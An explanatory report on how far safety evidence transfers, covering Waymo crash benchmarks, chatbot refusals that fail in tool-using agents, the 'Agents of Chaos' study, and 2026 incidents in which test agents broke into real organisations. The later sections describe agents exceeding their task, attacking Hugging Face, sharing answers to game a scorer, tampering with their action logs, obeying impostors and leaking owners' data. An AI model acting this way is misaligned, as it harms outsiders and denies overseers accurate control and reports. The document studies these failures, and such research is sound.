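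Crash rates also depend on the time of day. In San Francisco, Waymo did 40.5% of its driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers in 2016. Adjusting for this alone raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 12% for serious injuries. Chen and colleagues couldn't combine the two adjustments because the road-by-road traffic data included only daily averages.

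A later study used traffic data by hour to adjust for both. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, covered 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025. Humans driving at the same places and times as Waymo would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times as many crashes as the average human driver, depending on the outcome. The reductions against this adjusted benchmark were:

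| Outcome | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| Airbag opened | 86% | 80–93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78–100% |

Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would have been between 69% and 75%. The adjustment favours Waymo, and Waymo's employees designed it, but the reduction is large either way. Waymo publishes its mileage by map square, so outsiders can repeat the calculation for location.

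The adjustment to the human crash benchmark should change as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with fewer human crashes than the rest of the city, so the adjustment lowered the benchmark slightly. After the cars moved into the busy northeast, it raised the benchmark by more than 30%. An analyst who kept using the early benchmark would have concluded that the cars were driving worse, when they were actually driving on harder streets.

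Companies can also choose a benchmark that makes their cars look safer. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, compared the crash rate over its first million driverless miles with that of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) argues that some of the assumptions used to estimate the human rate made it too high.

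### A city, a season or a freeway not yet driven

Waymo operates in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae, but its comparison with human drivers covers five areas. Any safety claim about the other cities therefore relies on crash data from elsewhere. Adjusting the benchmark can't fill this gap, because it changes only the figure for human drivers and doesn't show how the cars would perform on streets they haven't driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the validity of such comparisons depends on geography and the operational design domain (ODD).

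Waymo's existing results still provide some evidence about new cities. Its injury-crash rate has stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in five rather different places. If a new city combined the highest of those rates with the lowest human benchmark, Waymo would still have 56% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This argument is weaker because Waymo chose all five places, and a sixth may differ from them in some way that matters.

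Atlanta, the newest area in the data, shows how slowly evidence accumulates in a new city. Waymo's cars had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles there, against 56 for the human benchmark, which is enough data to put the reduction between roughly 74% and 95%. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta and lists this as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. By the method Waymo uses for its intervals, zero crashes in so few miles is compatible with a true serious-injury crash rate nearly twice the human one.

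Winter is a harder case. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the data on human drivers include it. Snow changes what the sensors detect and how the tyres grip, and these data contain no information about either effect. A company needs other evidence, such as tests with a safety driver, before it runs driverless cars in snow.

The mix of crash types may be different on freeways. On surface streets, Waymo reduced injury crashes between vehicles at intersections by 96%, but rear-end crashes by only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the human total. If they made up half, the same performance in each type of crash would give an overall reduction of about 68% instead of 82%. This assumes that the performance carries over to higher speeds, which can't be determined from surface-street data. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles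 for a comparison, although *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, already provides human benchmarks for one.

### Fatal crashes

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts the American death rate in 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would die over the distance in Waymo's comparison. At half that rate, one or two would die, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and counts people rather than crashed vehicles. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately, and combines them with serious injuries.

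As further evidence, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can cover crashes too rare to measure on the road, but the results depend on how realistically the simulator models the cars and people involved. The test also includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it would miss deaths that a driverless car might cause in ways a human wouldn't.

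Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can act as public relations, playing down unusual situations and minor incidents. Waymo replies that it uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough before each release, and uses crash figures only afterwards to check that decision.

### School buses in Austin

In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation the following month. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year,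 all recorded by cameras on the buses. Five of them happened after a software update that Waymo said would fix the problem.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, which would have narrowed the ODD by time of day. Waymo refused. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and noted that nobody had been hurt. The district reported more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry.

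All these events happened on ordinary streets inside the declared domain. None appeared in the injury figures, because the cars hit no one. Waymo's figures for Austin imply about 11 injury crashes up to June 2026, compared with about 68 for human drivers. Even if all 19 passes had injured a child, the total would have been about 30, and Waymo could still have reported 56% fewer injury crashes than humans.

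Waymo's chief safety officer answered the criticism partly by citing the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries, though he accepted that the cars should behave better. That rate is relevant to whether the service makes streets safer overall, but it is poor evidence about how the cars behave around stopped buses, because those encounters account for a tiny share of the miles. To tell whether Waymo was worse than local drivers, who also pass stopped buses illegally, one would need to know how often each group met a stopped bus.

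A human driver who misunderstands the rule endangers the children on one route, but every car in a fleet that shares software may make the same mistake. An update can fix the mistake, or fail to fix it, across the whole fleet at once.

### Safety performance indicators

Crash totals respond slowly to a problem like this, so safety engineers also monitor narrower claims. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write for the safety cases of autonomous products, uses *safety performance indicators*. For each indicator, engineers choose a measurement and a threshold in advance and attach them to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in serious doubt, and the engineers have to find out why, even if no one has been hurt.

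For school buses, the claim might be that a car illegally passes a stopped bus at most once in 1,000 encounters. The indicator would be the share of encounters that end in an illegal pass. If the claim is true and the fleet meets 50 stopped buses in its first week of term, the chance of one or more illegal passes is about 5%, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 850. Two illegal passes that week would be strong evidence against the claim, months before any effect appeared in injury statistics.

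The calculation requires counts of both encounters and failures, and a way of detecting failures that doesn't depend on the software under test. If a car passes a bus because it failed to recognise the flashing lights, its own log may record no encounter. Engineers can find these missed cases by running a slower, more accurate program over the recordings afterwards, or by using outside sources such as the Austin bus cameras.

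Choosing the threshold beforehand prevents a company from explaining away a bad number after seeing it. Scanlon and colleagues make a similar case for publishing crash benchmarks early, because a company with a lot of data could otherwise wait for a favourable result and report only that. However, indicators, like the supplier's list of assumptions, miss situations that nobody thought of. Engineers who never thought of school buses as a separate situation would have had no claim about them to monitor.

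### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under a standing general order. The threshold is low, so the reports include many minor contacts. Infobae reported a total of 797 Waymo crashes in six months. IIHS researchers examined 736 reported crashes on public roads and judged that a person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

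The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. At the end of 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company except Waymo that had published its mileage in enough detail. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, has said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Even small changes to the form can matter to researchers. An amendment in June 2025 removed the crash's zip code, and NHTSA restored it that September.

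Illegally passing a bus isn't a crash, so the order doesn't cover it, but other duties can. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA of a safety defect within five working days, even if no one has been hurt, but only once it has concluded that the defect exists. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

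## Chatbot refusals carried over to agents and robots

A driverless car has a declared operating domain, even though nobody can list everything it will meet there, but a chatbot's refusal rate has no such domain. Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, by rewarding replies that people or other models rate as harmless. To measure the result, researchers send the model a set of harmful requests and count how many it declines. A refusal rate of 95% means the model declined 95% of those requests in its written replies.

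The result depends on at least four validity conditions if someone wants to treat it as evidence of safe behaviour:

1. One person gives all the instructions, so the model never has to work out whom to obey.
2. The model has no tools. It can only write, so a written refusal settles the matter.
3. The harm is visible in the request itself.
4. The request has no physical surroundings that could change its consequences.

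All four are true of an ordinary chat window, so there was little reason to write them down. They can fail when a company uses the same model to control a robot or turns it into an *AI agent*, which acts through tools such as a browser, a file system or email.

### Chatbots with a browser

Researchers were already comparing chatbot and agent use in 2024. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) paired each of 100 harmful requests to a chatbot with a matching request to an agent that could use a web browser. One chat request was for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number. The browser version asked for a similar email to a particular address.

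When the researchers asked directly, GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 harmful tasks as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent. The agent therefore attempted at least 62 of the 88 tasks that the chatbot had not, or 70%. Jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's refusals) that people had developed against chatbots also worked on the agent. With several of them, it attempted all 100 tasks. Kumar and colleagues changed the wording as little as they could but had to add details such as a recipient, so the browser was not quite the only difference.

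*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar result by Chiang and colleagues. Their web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of a set of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them on its own.

Refusal training partly carried over to agents. In *AgentHarm* (2024), a test of harmful tasks that require tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 refused at least 75% of the tasks without a jailbreak. On the web tasks in *SafeArena* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of direct harmful requests, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. A developer could not have predicted which of these rates to expect from a model just by knowing that it refused reliably in chat.

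Newer models do better on AgentHarm. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 50 AgentHarm tasks on eleven models available in early 2026. Ten had unsafe rates between 4% and 20%, and the eleventh, Grok 4.20, had a rate of 74%. The low rates are encouraging, but the tasks were public and may have been in some models' training data.

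### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version for a model with tools. A program then checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval. Their main measure is

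(requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When given tools, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, or 52%. The table also shows how the rate changed when the model's standing instructions included safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, all instructions | Neutral instructions | Safety reminders |
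|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R's low rate of such failures is little evidence that it handles harmful requests safely, because it called a tool on only 11% of them, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

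All five are open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, well short of the most capable systems. The versions for models with tools also name the tools, so both the wording and the model's abilities change. A third version, with the new wording but no tools, would separate the two effects.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal states, which are long lists of numbers computed while a model processes a prompt. They averaged these lists over harmful chat prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a "refusal direction". The further a prompt's internal state lies along this direction, the stronger the refusal signal.

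In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. When the researchers reset the signal to its level in chat, 13% to 90% of unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the gap, and strengthening it is a crude remedy.

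More capable models can also refuse in words and still make the forbidden call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in six regulated fields. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used a jailbreak. With neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Most of this difference came from Claude using tools less often. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of cases.

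When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times, but in 211 of those runs (79%) it also made a forbidden call. For Claude, the share was 7%. Cartagena and Teixeira still counted 219 such contradictions across the six models when the models were given safety reminders.

Some of these contradictions may be less serious than they sound. The scoring program read only the model's final reply, after the tool calls had ended, and in most of the fields any call to a tool that retrieves sensitive data was forbidden. A model could have opened a record, found that the request was improper and declined to pass the data on. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that the order of events doesn't always reveal what a model was doing.

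Their count of leaks avoids this problem, because it includes only runs in which personal data appeared in the reply after a forbidden call. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 leaked data in 46% of runs and Claude in 11%. Safety reminders cut these rates to 19% and 1%. Software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output also reduced leaks for all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted the calls. A company that relies on such software therefore has to keep it in place.

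### The same sentence in two kitchens

For a robot, whether an instruction is safe can also depend on the physical surroundings. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to heat the soup in the microwave. This is harmless if the soup is in a china bowl, but if it is in a metal pan, sparks could start a fire. A model that judges only the instruction must treat both cases alike, so it will either create a hazard when the soup is in the pan or refuse a harmless request when it is in the bowl.

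More refusal training on text can't solve this, because the text is the same whether the request is safe or dangerous. The robot has to detect the pan, recognize that metal in a microwave can start a fire, and change its plan. Usually it shouldn't refuse, but should pour the soup into a bowl as a person would.

Li and colleagues summarise three tests of such abilities in simulated homes. SafeAgentBench contains 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. The robots tested rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions, and the highest rate of dangerous outcomes on detailed instructions was 69%. AGENTSAFE scores perception, planning and execution separately. Even models with strong perception almost never rejected its hazardous instructions.

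IS-Bench checks whether a robot takes precautions at the right point in a household task. Instructing models to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. All three tests used simulators, and the earliest dates from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to what current robots would do in real homes. The tests also don't measure how much less safe a model becomes when it moves from chat to a robot. That would require giving the same model the same instructions with and without the simulated room.

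### Six agents and twenty researchers

A chatbot can treat whoever is typing as its user, but an assistant with its own email account also receives messages from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks interacting with them, including trying to make them fail. Each agent ran on a virtual machine isolated from anyone's personal computer. It had lasting memory, email, an account on the chat platform Discord, and a shell for running commands, and it could rewrite its own operating instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

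Each agent had an owner, who configured it and had authority over it. Other people, whom the researchers call non-owners, could also contact it. The paper presents eleven case studies.

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. A secret | To hide a non-owner's secret, an agent wiped its own email set-up. It reported the secret deleted, but the email was still on the provider's server. |
| 2. Obeying non-owners | Agents ran commands and transferred files for people who were not their owners. One handed over a list of 124 emails and the text of nine. |
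| 3. Private data | An agent disclosed its owner's social security and bank account numbers. |
| 4. Endless tasks | Two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days. A request to monitor a file left two programs running with no end point. |
| 5. Overload | About ten emails with large attachments put an owner's mail server out of action. |
| 6. The provider's limits | An agent's replies on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an unexplained error. |
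| 7. Guilt | After an agent had named people without their consent, one of them pressed it into deleting records and agreeing to leave the server. Its owner then intervened. |
| 8. A false owner | An agent accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its memory and instruction files. |
| 9. Cooperation | One agent helped another learn to download research papers. |
| 10. Outside rules | An agent followed rules in a document that a non-owner could edit. It tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the Discord server. |
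| 11. A false accusation | At an impostor's request, an agent emailed a fabricated accusation to its contacts. |

The ninth case is mostly a success, and the eleventh took place after the two weeks had ended.

In the third case, the harm was no longer visible in the request. The agent refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number contained in an email. When he asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number included. The agent would have passed a test that contained only the first request.

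The impersonation in the eighth case first failed in a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher, because the agent detected that the account wasn't its owner's. It succeeded in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of that exchange and relied on the displayed name. Robots that count their teammates by name have a similar weakness. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent the owner's permanent account number, which would help on Discord but not on a platform without such a number.

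The paper also describes five attempts that failed. Agents refused to forge an email's sender, to alter stored emails and to spread planted instructions to other agents. In another case, one of the Claude agents refused a non-owner's file request that the other had carried out. The agent that refused warned the other, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. The two agents had the same underlying model but first gave different answers, which is a reason not to conclude much from any single refusal.

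In the fifth attempt, a researcher claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Two agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the account the impostor supposedly controlled, a method that would have failed if the account had really been stolen.

### What a study without a control group can establish

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that agents set up in this way obey only their owners, so that claim no longer holds. Shapira and colleagues write that they aimed only to show that critical vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often failures occur.

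The study couldn't have given a failure rate, because the researchers didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They count at least ten significant security breaches, and ten would be a rate of 50% if there were 20 attempts but 0.5% if there were 2,000. The participants were also experts asked to look for weaknesses, and strangers who write to an ordinary assistant may try less hard or much harder.

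Without a control group, the study can't show what caused a failure either. The researchers would have had to send the same requests to agents without memory to find out whether memory made the agents easier to manipulate. They would also have needed to test the same models in a plain chat to see whether refusal training had failed to carry over. A human assistant would be another useful comparison, since people also forward emails without reading them closely.

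Some of the failures had ordinary technical causes. The agent that wiped its email set-up had no tool for deleting a single message, and the early-stage software often failed to run scheduled tasks. Shapira and colleagues separate such problems from one they consider fundamental: a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, so it can't reliably tell who has the authority to give an order. That argument is based on how the models work, and the case studies only illustrate it. If it is right, owners need checks outside the model, such as software that verifies an account before passing on a command.

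### Forty benchmarks

Most evidence about agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. In 34 of them, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that often has simplified or imitation tools. Four use containers, which are also isolated but run real tools. One uses live systems, and in the last, a language model generates the tools' responses.

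Only five of the 40 benchmarks are containerised or live, and 26 give the agent a small, fixed set of tools. Twenty-four score only safety, so an agent that refused every task, harmful or not, could get a perfect result. Li and colleagues also found that nobody had validated the benchmark results against data on incidents in real deployments, so it is not yet known whether a low score for unsafe behaviour predicts few incidents.

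The review argues that more realistic benchmarks reveal more unsafe behaviour. OpenAgentSafety, which uses containers, reports unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of its safety-relevant tasks, even when the user asks for nothing harmful. ToolEmu, which imitates the tools, reports a failure rate of 23.9%. This comparison is weak because the two benchmarks use different tasks and models, and the 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu. Running the same agents on the same tasks at both levels of realism would be a better test.

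The review also argues, more convincingly, that some agents pass a security test only because they aren't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. Such a pass is valid only while the agent lacks that ability, which a better model may have.

Li and colleagues also ran four benchmarks on twelve models to see whether the same models were safest on each. The table shows unsafe rates for four of the models on three of the benchmarks, each of which puts the models under a different kind of pressure.

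| Model | Harmful request from the user (AgentHarm) | Instructions planted in data (AgentDojo) | Pressure to meet a target (ODCV-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

A buyer would avoid Grok based on the first column alone but choose it based on the second. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they don't, was 0.10 across the four benchmarks. This doesn't prove that the rankings are unrelated, because only eleven models had complete results, and ten of those scored zero on the fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them.

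InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, tests whether models follow planted instructions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them in every AgentDojo case and in none of the InjecAgent cases. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo scores reflect a real weakness, because the models' results were similar across several simulated workplaces. But a scoring fault shared by all the workplaces would produce the same pattern. Until someone explains the difference between the two benchmarks' results, neither score is a safe basis for predicting how these models would respond to planted instructions elsewhere.

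### The case for sandboxes

Sandboxed tests are cheaper and faster than live studies. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 for some 17,500 runs, less than a cent each, and collected all their data in two days. At that price, researchers can repeat each test and measure how much the results vary.

Researchers running a closed test can change one thing and keep the rest the same. When Cartagena and Teixeira added safety reminders without changing the tasks, tools or data, the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%, so they could attribute the rise to the reminders. In *Agents of Chaos*, each conversation could alter an agent's memory or instructions, so nobody could repeat a case from exactly the same starting point.

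Most importantly, a sandbox protects other people, as long as the isolation holds. Kumar and colleagues built 40 imitation websites so that their agents wouldn't post harmful material on real ones. For the 23 tasks that needed the real internet, the researchers watched the agents and were ready to intervene. The live agents in *Agents of Chaos* had no sandbox around their email, and people complained when one agent sent out the false accusation.

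A failure in a sandbox is a good reason to investigate before deployment. A pass is weaker evidence, partly because a model may behave differently if it can tell that the tools are fake. To learn how well a pass predicts safe behavior in deployment, researchers would have to compare sandbox scores with the rate of incidents there. Companies would need to count the tasks their agents perform as well as the incidents, just as calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven.

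## AI agent tests whose isolation was assumed

A sandbox matters most when the agent inside it has been told to attack. AI developers test how well a new model can break into computer systems, usually with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must get into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To learn the most the model can do, so that they can design safeguards before release, developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking. They usually run the test on machines cut off from the internet.

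The claims that a test harms nobody outside it and that its score measures hacking skill both depend on the test being isolated. The score doesn't measure hacking skill if the agent can find the answer online or get it from another agent. Between April and July 2026, agents from several developers got into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

### An open connection at a contractor

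Anthropic uses outside firms for some tests of its Claude models, including Irregular, which simulates business networks for AI developers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes how Claude got from Irregular's tests into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's prompts told the model that it had no internet access. Because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, the machines did have access without either company knowing.

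The worst damage came from four runs of one test, in which Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a third test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

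Anthropic found these six runs among 141,006 in which Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them on 23 and 24 July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. The two organisations it could contact hadn't noticed anything.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have missed the six bad runs among the 141,006, since a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including one. The open connection was much easier to find, since anyone could have tried to reach an outside address from a test machine before the first run. Anthropic says that checking every internet path in advance might have prevented the incidents, and that both companies could have read the logs more thoroughly.

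Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human error. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this site was little known. Irregular now plans to agree on each test's set-up more clearly with its customers and to repeat the checks before every run, because someone can register a matching domain after the first check.

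Other developers' models also reached real systems during tests. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta was affected too. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's mistake had given the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. Meta had not released a full incident report, so it is unclear how long that case went unnoticed.

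Irregular's account is hard to verify. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular may be counting only the scenario that several customers shared, but it doesn't say so. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a critic named Woodward, who objected that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the post.

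Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It has promised to monitor more transcripts continuously and to check its contractors more rigorously. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in AI training.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI ran its own sandbox, so it alone was responsible for checking it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Agents in these tests had no direct internet access and got software packages from an internal service instead of public sites. OpenAI also intended them to work without contacting each other. But the package service had undiscovered flaws, and by late May some agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

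OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes several warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network led responders to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
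| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in at the package service | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the known flaws. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the package service's accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, about eight weeks after agents first reached the internet without permission.

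OpenAI already had monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says the current version of its monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That test favours the monitor, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it tests its most capable models with tools. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the 27 June alert, responders would probably have had to stop the test, because they already knew the activity was real. OpenAI is also adding independent layers of network isolation around its sandboxes.

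### What the scores measured

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

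The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent obtained its flag, so a calculated one would have passed.

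The agents didn't know this. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check for the intended method. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had a flag that would have passed, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Communication between agents can make a score much too high. Suppose one agent in 50 can solve a task alone. If 100 agents work in isolation, about two will succeed. If the first to succeed posts its answer where the rest can read it, all 100 may pass, and the developer will overestimate a single agent's ability fifty-fold. Communication can also make a score too low. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and some of them crashed.

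The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of those METR examined, agents had tampered with the record of their actions so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR noticed were small trials, but METR can't rule out others that were harder to detect. Investigators therefore need a record that the agent can't alter, such as a network log kept on a separate machine.

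METR's count of messages is more reliable than its conclusions about motives, because the count comes from a copy of the board. To judge motives, the investigators had to interpret more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days at OpenAI. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They couldn't run the other model, which was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

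### Runs with deliberate internet access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

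Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models, because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

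In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, more than any technical barrier, stopped them.

A sealed test would have missed this behaviour unless its designers had thought to add a simulated maintainer. An open test can reveal actions that nobody anticipated. Irregular makes a related argument for controlled internet access, saying that a test without it may be unrealistic because real attackers use the internet.

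Some of the burden of an open test falls on people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer had to deal with an attacker without knowing that it was part of a government test. GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify its users. A test without working filters can expose outsiders to more danger than the released product would, so a developer can't justify it by saying the public will soon encounter the model anyway.

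AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover what the agents could do on the open internet. General security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run.

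### Faulty tests and misbehaving models

An open internet connection explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not why it attacked the company or continued the attack. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model act as its developers intend. Its prompts had misled Claude about internet access, and the task was to break into a target.

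This explanation fits the start of each incident better than the end. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic sees these results as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that the comparison was not controlled. Each model faced a different scenario, and two of the three incidents consist of a single run.

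The OpenAI agents had less excuse. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. The impossible tasks were a fault in the test and help explain why the agents looked for other routes. But the agents still had a choice, since some in the same situation refused to take part.

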